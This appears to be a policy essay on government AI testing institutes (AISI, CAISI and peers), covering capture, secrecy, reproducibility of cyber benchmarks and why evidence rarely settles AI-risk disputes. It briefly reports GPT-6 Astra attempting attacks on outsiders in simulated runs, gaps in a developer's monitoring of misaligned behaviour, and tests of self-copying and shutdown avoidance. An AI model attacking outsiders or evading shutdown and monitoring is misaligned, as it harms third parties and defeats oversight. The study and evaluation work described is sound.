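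Supporters also hope that the move will bring more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that government struggles to hire testers who could easily earn more elsewhere. But Congress sets the appropriation, and members of both parties wanted to increase it before any officials moved. The centre does not need to report to the White House to get a larger budget, and congressional funding gives it some protection from the president.

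The argument about influence is better, but it justifies a smaller change than the reported plan. Officials could brief the White House daily and still answer to NIST, as long as they put each finding in writing before political staff see it. The danger arises when the people who decide what to do about a model also control the careers of those who test it.

### How other governments have organised testing

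The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Most are much smaller than AISI. The funding and staff figures below mostly date from the institutes' first years, so they indicate scale rather than current spending.

| Body | Host | Size | Powers over companies | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Over 125 staff in 2025, most not testers | Can demand access, fine developers and order a recall | Supervising general-purpose models under the AI Act |
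| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | A few dozen staff | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre at its founding | None | Research on testing, including in several languages |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | None of its own | Risk evaluation and policy research |
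| Canada | The federal industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | None | Safety research, much of it through outside scientists |
| France | No separate legal body; the defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry coordinate it | Draws on four existing organisations | None of its own | Joining up state research and testing |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | A hub with university partners | None | Research on bias, deepfakes and testing tools |
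| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Still being set up in May 2026 | None | Monitoring and testing capabilities, risks and harms |

Britain, Canada and Australia each set up their evaluation body as a unit inside a ministry. Australia's ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy had started as the first general manager of the country's institute, and that the institute was not a standalone regulator. A government can set up such a unit quickly, without a new law, and ministers will probably listen to it, but they can also redirect it just as quickly. British ministers changed AISI's remit in 2025 and its ministry in 2026.

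The United States put its testers in NIST, a standards agency, and Japan similarly chose a technical agency. The hope is that testers will share the agency's reputation for neutral measurement. The White House removed Burns despite NIST's long record, so that reputation offers less protection than a fixed term would.

France and India rely on a network of existing research organisations, while Singapore and South Korea each use a single research institution. Academics with secure jobs can contradict a minister at less personal risk than a civil servant can. A network can also draw on more kinds of expertise than a small office could hire. But because several organisations share the work, it may be unclear who is responsible for a verdict on a particular model, and secret material is harder to share.

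The EU placed its evaluation body, the AI Office, within the European Commission, which also regulates AI developers. This gives the Office a right of access but may make developers more guarded. The Commission is also a political body with an interest in trade and investment, so the Office's legal power over companies does not make it independent of politicians.

China has no single institute. In February 2025 it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing organisations such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association represents China abroad, while its members carry out their own research and testing. A separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles regulation. Some of the association's members are both developers of large models and potential testers. The association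 is not part of the International Network.

### Has industry captured the testers?

*Capture* occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It is a reasonable worry here because staff move between AI companies and government, and the testers depend on companies for access.

Much of the staff movement is from industry to government. Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, and two other senior AISI scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside the companies have worked on frontier models, so a rule against hiring from industry would leave the testers much less competent. Kratsios wants the American centre to recruit people for "tours of duty". This would bring in current expertise, but a tester who expects to return to industry in two years may not want to offend a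 future employer.

In Britain, the best-known moves in the other direction involve politicians and their advisers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reports that the committee that vets such appointments banned both men from lobbying for two years. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reports that the committee also warned that Sunak's role could offer "unfair access and influence". Sunak has promised to give the earnings to charity. These moves may affect what ministers hear about AI regulation, but they do not give Anthropic employees a role in AISI's tests.

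A conflict of interest at another British body shows how hard such ties are to manage. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to stay on after taking a senior job at Anthropic. The science minister told Parliament that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use ARIA's information to help it.

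Clifford's appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Officials had considered recusal sufficient, but two days later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called the double role "a clear conflict of interest", and Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair two days after that. For the handover period, the government also banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and required fortnightly reports. An evaluation body needs public trust even more than ARIA does, so its rules on conflicts should probably be stricter and published in advance.

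AISI relies on companies for more than access to models. In late 2025 it began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). It was also working more closely with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under the companies' broader agreements with the British government. The government announced its agreement with Anthropic, on using AI for economic growth, in the same press release as AISI's new name. So ministers want investment and technology from companies whose products AISI may have to criticise. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will go further and accept up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

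AISI's unflattering reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that these ties have not made it lenient towards its partners. It published the first despite the government's agreement with Anthropic, and the second while Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was still its chief technology officer.

However, published reports are a poor way to detect subtler forms of capture. A lenient tester might never run the most awkward test, or might not publish the result. Both reports also came after an incident that AISI could hardly have ignored. A better check is for outsiders to read the underlying records, as METR is doing with the transcripts of the July incident, and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

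The American centre is harder to judge because it has released so little in recent months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do that because it expects gentle treatment, or because it wants a credible tester to confirm that its models are safe. A credible tester would also be useful to everyone else, as long as it could publish an unfavourable result about OpenAI as easily as a favourable one.

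## When a test result becomes shared evidence

Outsiders can tell whether a tester has been lenient only if they can examine its work. *Shared evidence* is a result that the parties to a dispute can all see, understand and check. It has to meet three conditions:

- *Seeing.* Every party can read the result.
- *Understanding.* Every party can find out how the testers got it, including which version of the model they used, its tools and budget, and the scoring rule.
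- *Repeating.* Every party, or someone it trusts, can run the test and get the same result.

Whether evidence is shared depends on who is arguing. AISI and Anthropic exchanged findings about Mythos 5 as they worked, so they had shared evidence before anyone else could read it. But a published score is not shared evidence if no outsider can tell what it measures.

### What the public can see

AISI at first reported mainly to the government and to the companies whose models it tested, and it did not regularly publish results for named models until 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The older figure came from internal tests that AISI had not published at the time, when people were already arguing about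 whether to restrict open-weight models. Readers can examine only the recent results, so they have to take AISI's word that the gap has narrowed.

Companies publish some of AISI's findings themselves. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre, as Transformer noted in July.

It is harder to establish what the American centre, CAISI, has stopped publishing. In June 2026 administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, adds that CAISI went on testing models internally. In November the Associated Press wrote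 that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's own list of the centre's work contains several items from after June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Reports on joint tests with AISI of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models, including political censorship |
| December 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, including political censorship |
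| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, without censorship results |
| June 2026 | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing model assessments |
| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July 2026 | Joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 |
| After 14 August 2026 | An item on GLM-5.3 |
| Autumn 2026 or later | Guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing |

The halt on model assessments was short. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 9 June, and CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment less than six weeks later.

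CAISI had stopped publishing results on political censorship before the June instruction. In December 2025 it still reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. The report of 1 May on DeepSeek V4 Pro had no such figures. It came out a month before the executive order, so the June instruction cannot explain their absence. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre no longer published these results. The administration's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish them "as appropriate".

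NIST lists no reports devoted to an American model after the joint tests of late 2024, although the centre has agreements with five American developers and has kept testing their models. It still publishes some American models' scores for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on part of the Chrome browser. So the Associated Press's statement is too broad, but Americans can learn very little from the centre about the safety of the models most of them use.

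### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

A detailed report can help the wrong people. If testers explain exactly how a model broke into a network, a criminal can copy the method. Reports that are harmless individually may also be dangerous together. In 2026 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office removed all its public reports from its website. An official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

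Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and a tester that reveals them may not get the next model if access is voluntary. Tests also lose their value once developers can train on the questions. Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers, gave this reason for withholding the questions in DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it made with the American centre. It did publish findings from about 30 models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might serve a harmful purpose.

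Supporters of publication point to how readers use reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told the Pentagon that public reports help get critical faults fixed before they injure or kill service members. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, made a similar argument about AI testing in *CAISI Letter*, saying that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and give other researchers something to build on. In August, five Democratic senators added a commercial argument, writing that customers may switch to Chinese models if access to American ones depends on a "black-box" government process (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

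Secrecy also makes it harder to trust the people who impose it. The Pentagon had cut its testing office's staff by about 74% before it proposed a record budget. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at a taxpayers' group, called the timing suspicious. He may be wrong about the motive, but nobody outside the Pentagon can show that without the reports.

The arguments for secrecy justify withholding details such as test questions, working attacks and a company's designs, but rarely the finding itself. AISI's researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra tried to attack outsiders in 32% of simulated runs, a figure that would not help anyone carry out an attack. The five senators asked for the usual compromise, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in November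 to give a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Partial disclosure is also risky, because whoever chooses the parts can change the reader's conclusion without stating anything false. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

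A trusted reader with full access is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for publication when publishing would be dangerous. Although the public knows that the withheld examples made METR more worried about the monitoring, it cannot judge whether METR reacted too strongly or not strongly enough.

Software may eventually let outsiders confirm a model's test score without seeing the questions. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the non-profit OpenMined to study ways of testing a model while keeping the model, the data or the questions confidential (CAISI, 2026). They have not yet announced a working system.

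### What a reader needs to know about a test

AISI has probably helped outsiders' understanding most through its software. Inspect, the testing program it released in 2024, sets out in code how a model receives a task, which tools it can use and how its answer is scored. Anyone with the code and the task can check these details instead of relying on a description. AISI has since released programs that isolate agents during a test, help people read long records of an agent's work, and stop a test once its estimates are precise enough. The American centre also runs its tests on Inspect, which makes the two bodies' methods easier to compare.

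Even with common software, testers make many choices that affect a score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists them unusually fully:

- *Version.* CAISI downloaded the model and ran a compressed form of it, because Z.ai appears to serve that form to its own users.
- *Prompt.* On mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without the prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower.
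- *Safeguards.* For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off, but left all models' trained-in tendency to refuse.
- *Check on the set-up.* CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public tests, to make sure that it had not configured the model badly.

CAISI's budget for its hacking challenges was 1 million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts for 23%, and all reading, including rereading, counts for another 2%. An agent rereads much of its record at every step, so the raw total can be far larger than the weighted one. For example, a run that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 500,000 are new, uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 815,000 weighted tokens. AISI's limit of 2.5 million was therefore not necessarily more generous than CAISI's 1 million.

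The scoring rule can matter even more. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in Chrome's software and awards up to 16 marks for each, for steps ranging from crashing the program to taking full control. CAISI reports the share of all marks that a model earns. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32%. Yet Kimi K3 took full control in none of the 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Reporting only the 32% or only the zero would be accurate but misleading.

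Governments have begun to agree on how to make and report such choices. The International Network's members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the Network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. In July it reported on a further meeting in Seoul, again listing both best practices and open questions. NIST calls the February agreement a preliminary consensus and notes that it reflects much of CAISI's own work, such as its draft guidance on benchmark tests.

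The agreed practices should help a reader in one member country understand a report from another. They are less useful in disputes with China, which is not a member. NIST has said that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", so Beijing has an easy reason to dismiss the methods as American policy.

### Running the test again

A joint test by two governments is weaker evidence than two separate tests, because a mistake in the shared set-up affects both teams. It is still better than a test by one government, since each team can question the other's work.

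The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their reports that November and December. Nobody else could repeat the tests while they were under way, because the models were not yet public.

The Network's joint exercise of July 2025 involved more governments. It covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or threaten cybersecurity, and AISI presented it as a way to improve testing methods rather than grade a model. Such exercises are useful mainly when the scores disagree. If several teams test the same model on the same tasks and get different results, the difference must come from chance or from how they tested, and they can check their prompts, tools and graders for the cause.

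Small disagreements arise even within one organisation. CAISI's own report put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the joint page on Kimi K3, published six days later, puts the same model at 24%. CAISI's figure has a margin of 0.9 points, apparently one standard error. If the second figure is about as precise, the 2.6-point difference is roughly two standard errors, which chance could just about explain. A change in the set-up could also explain it, but the later page does not mention the discrepancy.

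AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

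Publishing before the weights came out gave defenders a few days' warning. It also meant testing the model as Moonshot hosted it, which allowed only a small selection of tests. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. Once the weights were released, any laboratory with enough computing power could repeat that test, since ExploitBench is public. The Last Ones belongs to AISI, so most people still depend on the two governments for that result.

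### How many months behind?

Both bodies have tried to measure how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier. They look for an older frontier model with about the same ability and count the months between the two releases. The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from 3 months to 8 or more.

| Model | Tester | What the test covered | About level with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
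| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Reasoning and agent tasks | GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
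| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The table contains one good example of successful repetition. CAISI and AISI each compared GLM-5.2's hacking skill with that of earlier models, using largely different tasks and different budgets, and both found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6. A fault in one team's set-up is unlikely to explain why the two results agree.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what the testers measured. GLM-5.2 does better on short hacking tasks than on a long attack in a cyber range, where it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and it cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or could not sustain a long plan. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months also excludes DeepSeek's worst result, in which DeepSeek scored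 below a model that was released 7 months earlier and was not at the frontier.

The choice of questions explains much of the difference between DeepSeek and CAISI. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% and Opus 4.6 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers may have trained on public questions or similar ones, which would raise their models' scores. But GPQA-Diamond is also too easy for current models to show much difference between them, so the wider gap on PortBench does not prove that DeepSeek's model had seen the GPQA-Diamond answers.

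Measuring the gap between models in months can understate the difference in ability. CAISI rates models on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. It rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. When the frontier jumps, as it did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, other models can be much further behind in ability while only a few months behind in time. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind Opus 4.6, but its ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's.

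AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the April jump as quickly. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, soon did so on one test. Z.ai released it in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that Z.ai's open weights are dangerous, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

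AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a comparison at equal cost might show a smaller gap. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

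### Do the American reports serve national competition?

Some developers reacted with hostility to CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation" and argued that nobody would have written it if DeepSeek had not threatened American companies' market share. The mandate is not in dispute, because the AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier models from China, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out.

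CAISI stated in its May 2026 report that it had committed to a set of benchmarks before testing, rather than picking them by their results. This is the right reply to the charge of selective testing, though it would be stronger if CAISI had published the list beforehand. The set also changes between reports. The abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63% is missing from the GLM-5.2 results two months later, so the gaps of 8 and 6 months are not strictly comparable.

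The reports also include findings favorable to Chinese models, which propaganda would have left out. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI, which is independent of the US government, reached the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking skill.

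In one place CAISI made the disagreement look larger than it was. It wrote that, by DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, and contrasted this with its own estimate of eight months. But DeepSeek conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI compared its estimate with DeepSeek's benchmark scores and did not mention what DeepSeek had concluded from them.

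The measurements therefore look fairly sound, and the better criticism is about which models get a report. CAISI has published how readily GLM-5.2 answers dangerous questions about biology and how many attempts it takes to hijack it, but has included American models only for comparison. A reader who relied on these reports would know the weaknesses of Chinese models in some detail and could easily assume that American ones had few. A full report on an American model, with the same sections and tests, would answer Hartford better than any statement about method.

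## Whether shared evidence brings researchers to agree

AISI published its Trends Report partly to "promote a shared understanding" of AI among governments, industry and the public. But two people can agree on how a model did on a test and still expect very different things from AI. Whether a test result brings them closer depends partly on what they disagree about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

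People disagree about *facts* when they dispute something that is already true or false, such as whether Kimi K3 can complete a simulated attack on a company network. AISI answered that question by having the model attempt the attack ten times.

Two people can accept every published test result and still disagree about *forecasts*. One might put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the other at 25%. Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because researchers who quote different figures may be answering different questions. In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A person might reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could.

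Researchers can also disagree about what counts as evidence. Some give little weight to a theoretical argument with several steps, however careful it is. Others think such arguments are the best guide to events that have never happened.

Disagreements about values concern what people want and how much danger they would accept to get it. Two people who both put the chance of a disaster at 1% may still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to take that risk.

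The dispute over open-weight models is only partly about measurement. Testers can measure how far the models trail the frontier, but they can only forecast how soon the models will catch up. People also disagree about whether scores on a practice network are good evidence about real attacks, and about how much the freedom to study and adapt a model is worth. A better practice network would improve the measurement and perhaps the forecast, but it would not resolve the disagreement about the value of that freedom.

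### Four premises

The claim that shared evidence reduces disagreement depends on roughly these premises:

1. The dispute is about facts, or about forecasts that depend on facts.
2. Both sides trust the result.
3. The result bears on a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute.
4. Both sides read the result the same way.

Even if all four hold, one result may push people further apart.

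### What Bayes' rule predicts

Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns a result should multiply their odds on a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the result is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that some danger from AI is real, and a worried colleague thinks the chance is 50%. They then see a test result that both consider three times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. The colleague's go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%.

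Both researchers have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 49 percentage points to 72. More results of the same strength will eventually close the gap.

| Independent results | Sceptic | Worried colleague | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 75% | 72 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 90% | 82 |
| 4 | 45% | 98.8% | 54 |
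| 6 | 88% | 99.9% | 12 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.998% | 0.2 |

The colleague's odds are 99 times the sceptic's in every row, but the difference stops mattering once both are nearly certain. The results also have to be independent, so ten runs on one badly built test would not count as ten independent results.

If the sceptic thinks the test is uninformative, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the sceptic stays at 1% whatever the results. After ten results, the two researchers are 99 points apart. A sceptic who thinks each result is very slightly informative, with a ratio of 1.2, would reach only about 6% after the same ten results.

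Distrusting a result can be reasonable. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and a colleague thinks the chance is 50%. Both believe that one test in ten is faulty, that a faulty test reports danger half the time at random, and that a working test is always right. If the test reports danger, the colleague will think there is a 10% chance that it was faulty, while the sceptic, who found the result far more surprising, will think the chance is 85%. The sceptic may appear to the colleague to be making excuses, although they started with the same beliefs about the quality of tests. The result still raises the sceptic's estimate of the danger from 1% to 16%, and the colleague's from 50% to 95%.

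### Aumann's agreement theorem

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Two ideally rational people who start with the same *priors* (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) must give the same probability once their estimates are *common knowledge*. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

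The theorem is surprising because the two people never have to show each other their evidence. A standard example shows how this can work. There are four equally likely situations, and a danger is real only in situations 1 and 4. Alice can tell whether they are in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether they are in situation 4. They are actually in situation 1.

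1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so she says 50%. She would have said the same in 3 or 4, so Bob learns nothing.
2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 33%. This rules out situation 4, which Alice had already done.
3. Alice says 50% again. In situation 3, she would have used Bob's answer to rule out 4, and would now say 0%. Bob can therefore rule out 3.
4. Bob is left with 1 and 2, and says 50%.

AI researchers do not behave like Alice and Bob. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the two sides were about as far apart after four months of discussion as before, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. At least one of Aumann's assumptions must have failed. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and says it can be hard to make everybody's honest estimate common knowledge. The sceptic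 and the colleague in the table already had different priors before the first test.

### Do people reject evidence they dislike?

The Bayesian sceptic moves at least a little in the direction of the evidence, but a famous experiment suggested that real people move the other way. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it did not. The studies were fictional, and the experimenters varied which research method went with which finding. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted and more convincing. By the end, both groups reported holding their original views more strongly.

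If researchers behaved like this, publishing more evaluations could deepen their disagreement. But the psychologists had asked the students how much their own views had changed, and people may be bad at judging this. Guess and Coppock (2020) later ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment. They randomly assigned the evidence people saw, compared the groups' opinions, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence made people's views more extreme.

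Facts can weaken even beliefs that are thought to be immune to them. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recent studies found that talking with an AI durably weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory when the AI addressed their own reasons for believing it. The paper's new experiments found that this worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the facts probably caused much of the effect.

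The early finding that people judge unwelcome studies more harshly is more credible than the finding that such studies backfire. Some of that harshness may be rational, as in the example of the faulty test. The experiments also tested members of the public on topics where they had little reputation at stake. A researcher who has spent ten years arguing one side of the AI debate may be harder to persuade.

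### The search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and opponents held regular one-to-one video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

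The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate itself therefore changed forecasts even less than the shift in medians suggests.

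Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups agreed that there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

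The two groups disagreed mainly about speed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues traced this partly to different starting assumptions, or priors in Bayesian terms. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

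Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The best was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant, this question reduced the expected disagreement more than any other. This is encouraging for evaluation bodies, since AISI already tests many of these skills.

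The effect was small, however. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for one typical pair:

| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR does not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The alarming answer would widen the gap, as in the Bayesian example. On average, the pair expected to end up only about one point closer, mostly because they thought the reassuring answer was more likely. Other sceptics would react more strongly. Their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance.

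Participants also disagreed about what the result would mean. Most thought it would be bad news if METR found these abilities, but two worried participants said it would make them less worried, one because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. One of the two added that the answer varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown. Testers can prevent some of this disagreement by defining a positive result before they run the test.

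The views of the participants' own communities mattered more to them than most facts about AI. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the sceptics' would not change. An evaluation body that wants to persuade both groups should therefore probably ask people trusted by each group to check its work.

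This study is poor evidence about the effect of actual test results. It ended six months before Britain founded its institute, so it measured how people expected evidence to affect their views. The organisers also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, which makes agreement harder to reach. Scientists in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory.

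### Before and after a laboratory trial

In biology, researchers can compare how people said a result would change their views with what happened when it arrived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on an exam about troubleshooting experiments.

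Most participants did not expect that before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

If the experts had correctly predicted their own reactions, estimates should have risen about fivefold. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of forecasters, their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Because the two groups were different people, this does not prove that any individual failed to update, but it is a reason to doubt that people know in advance how much a test result will change their estimates.

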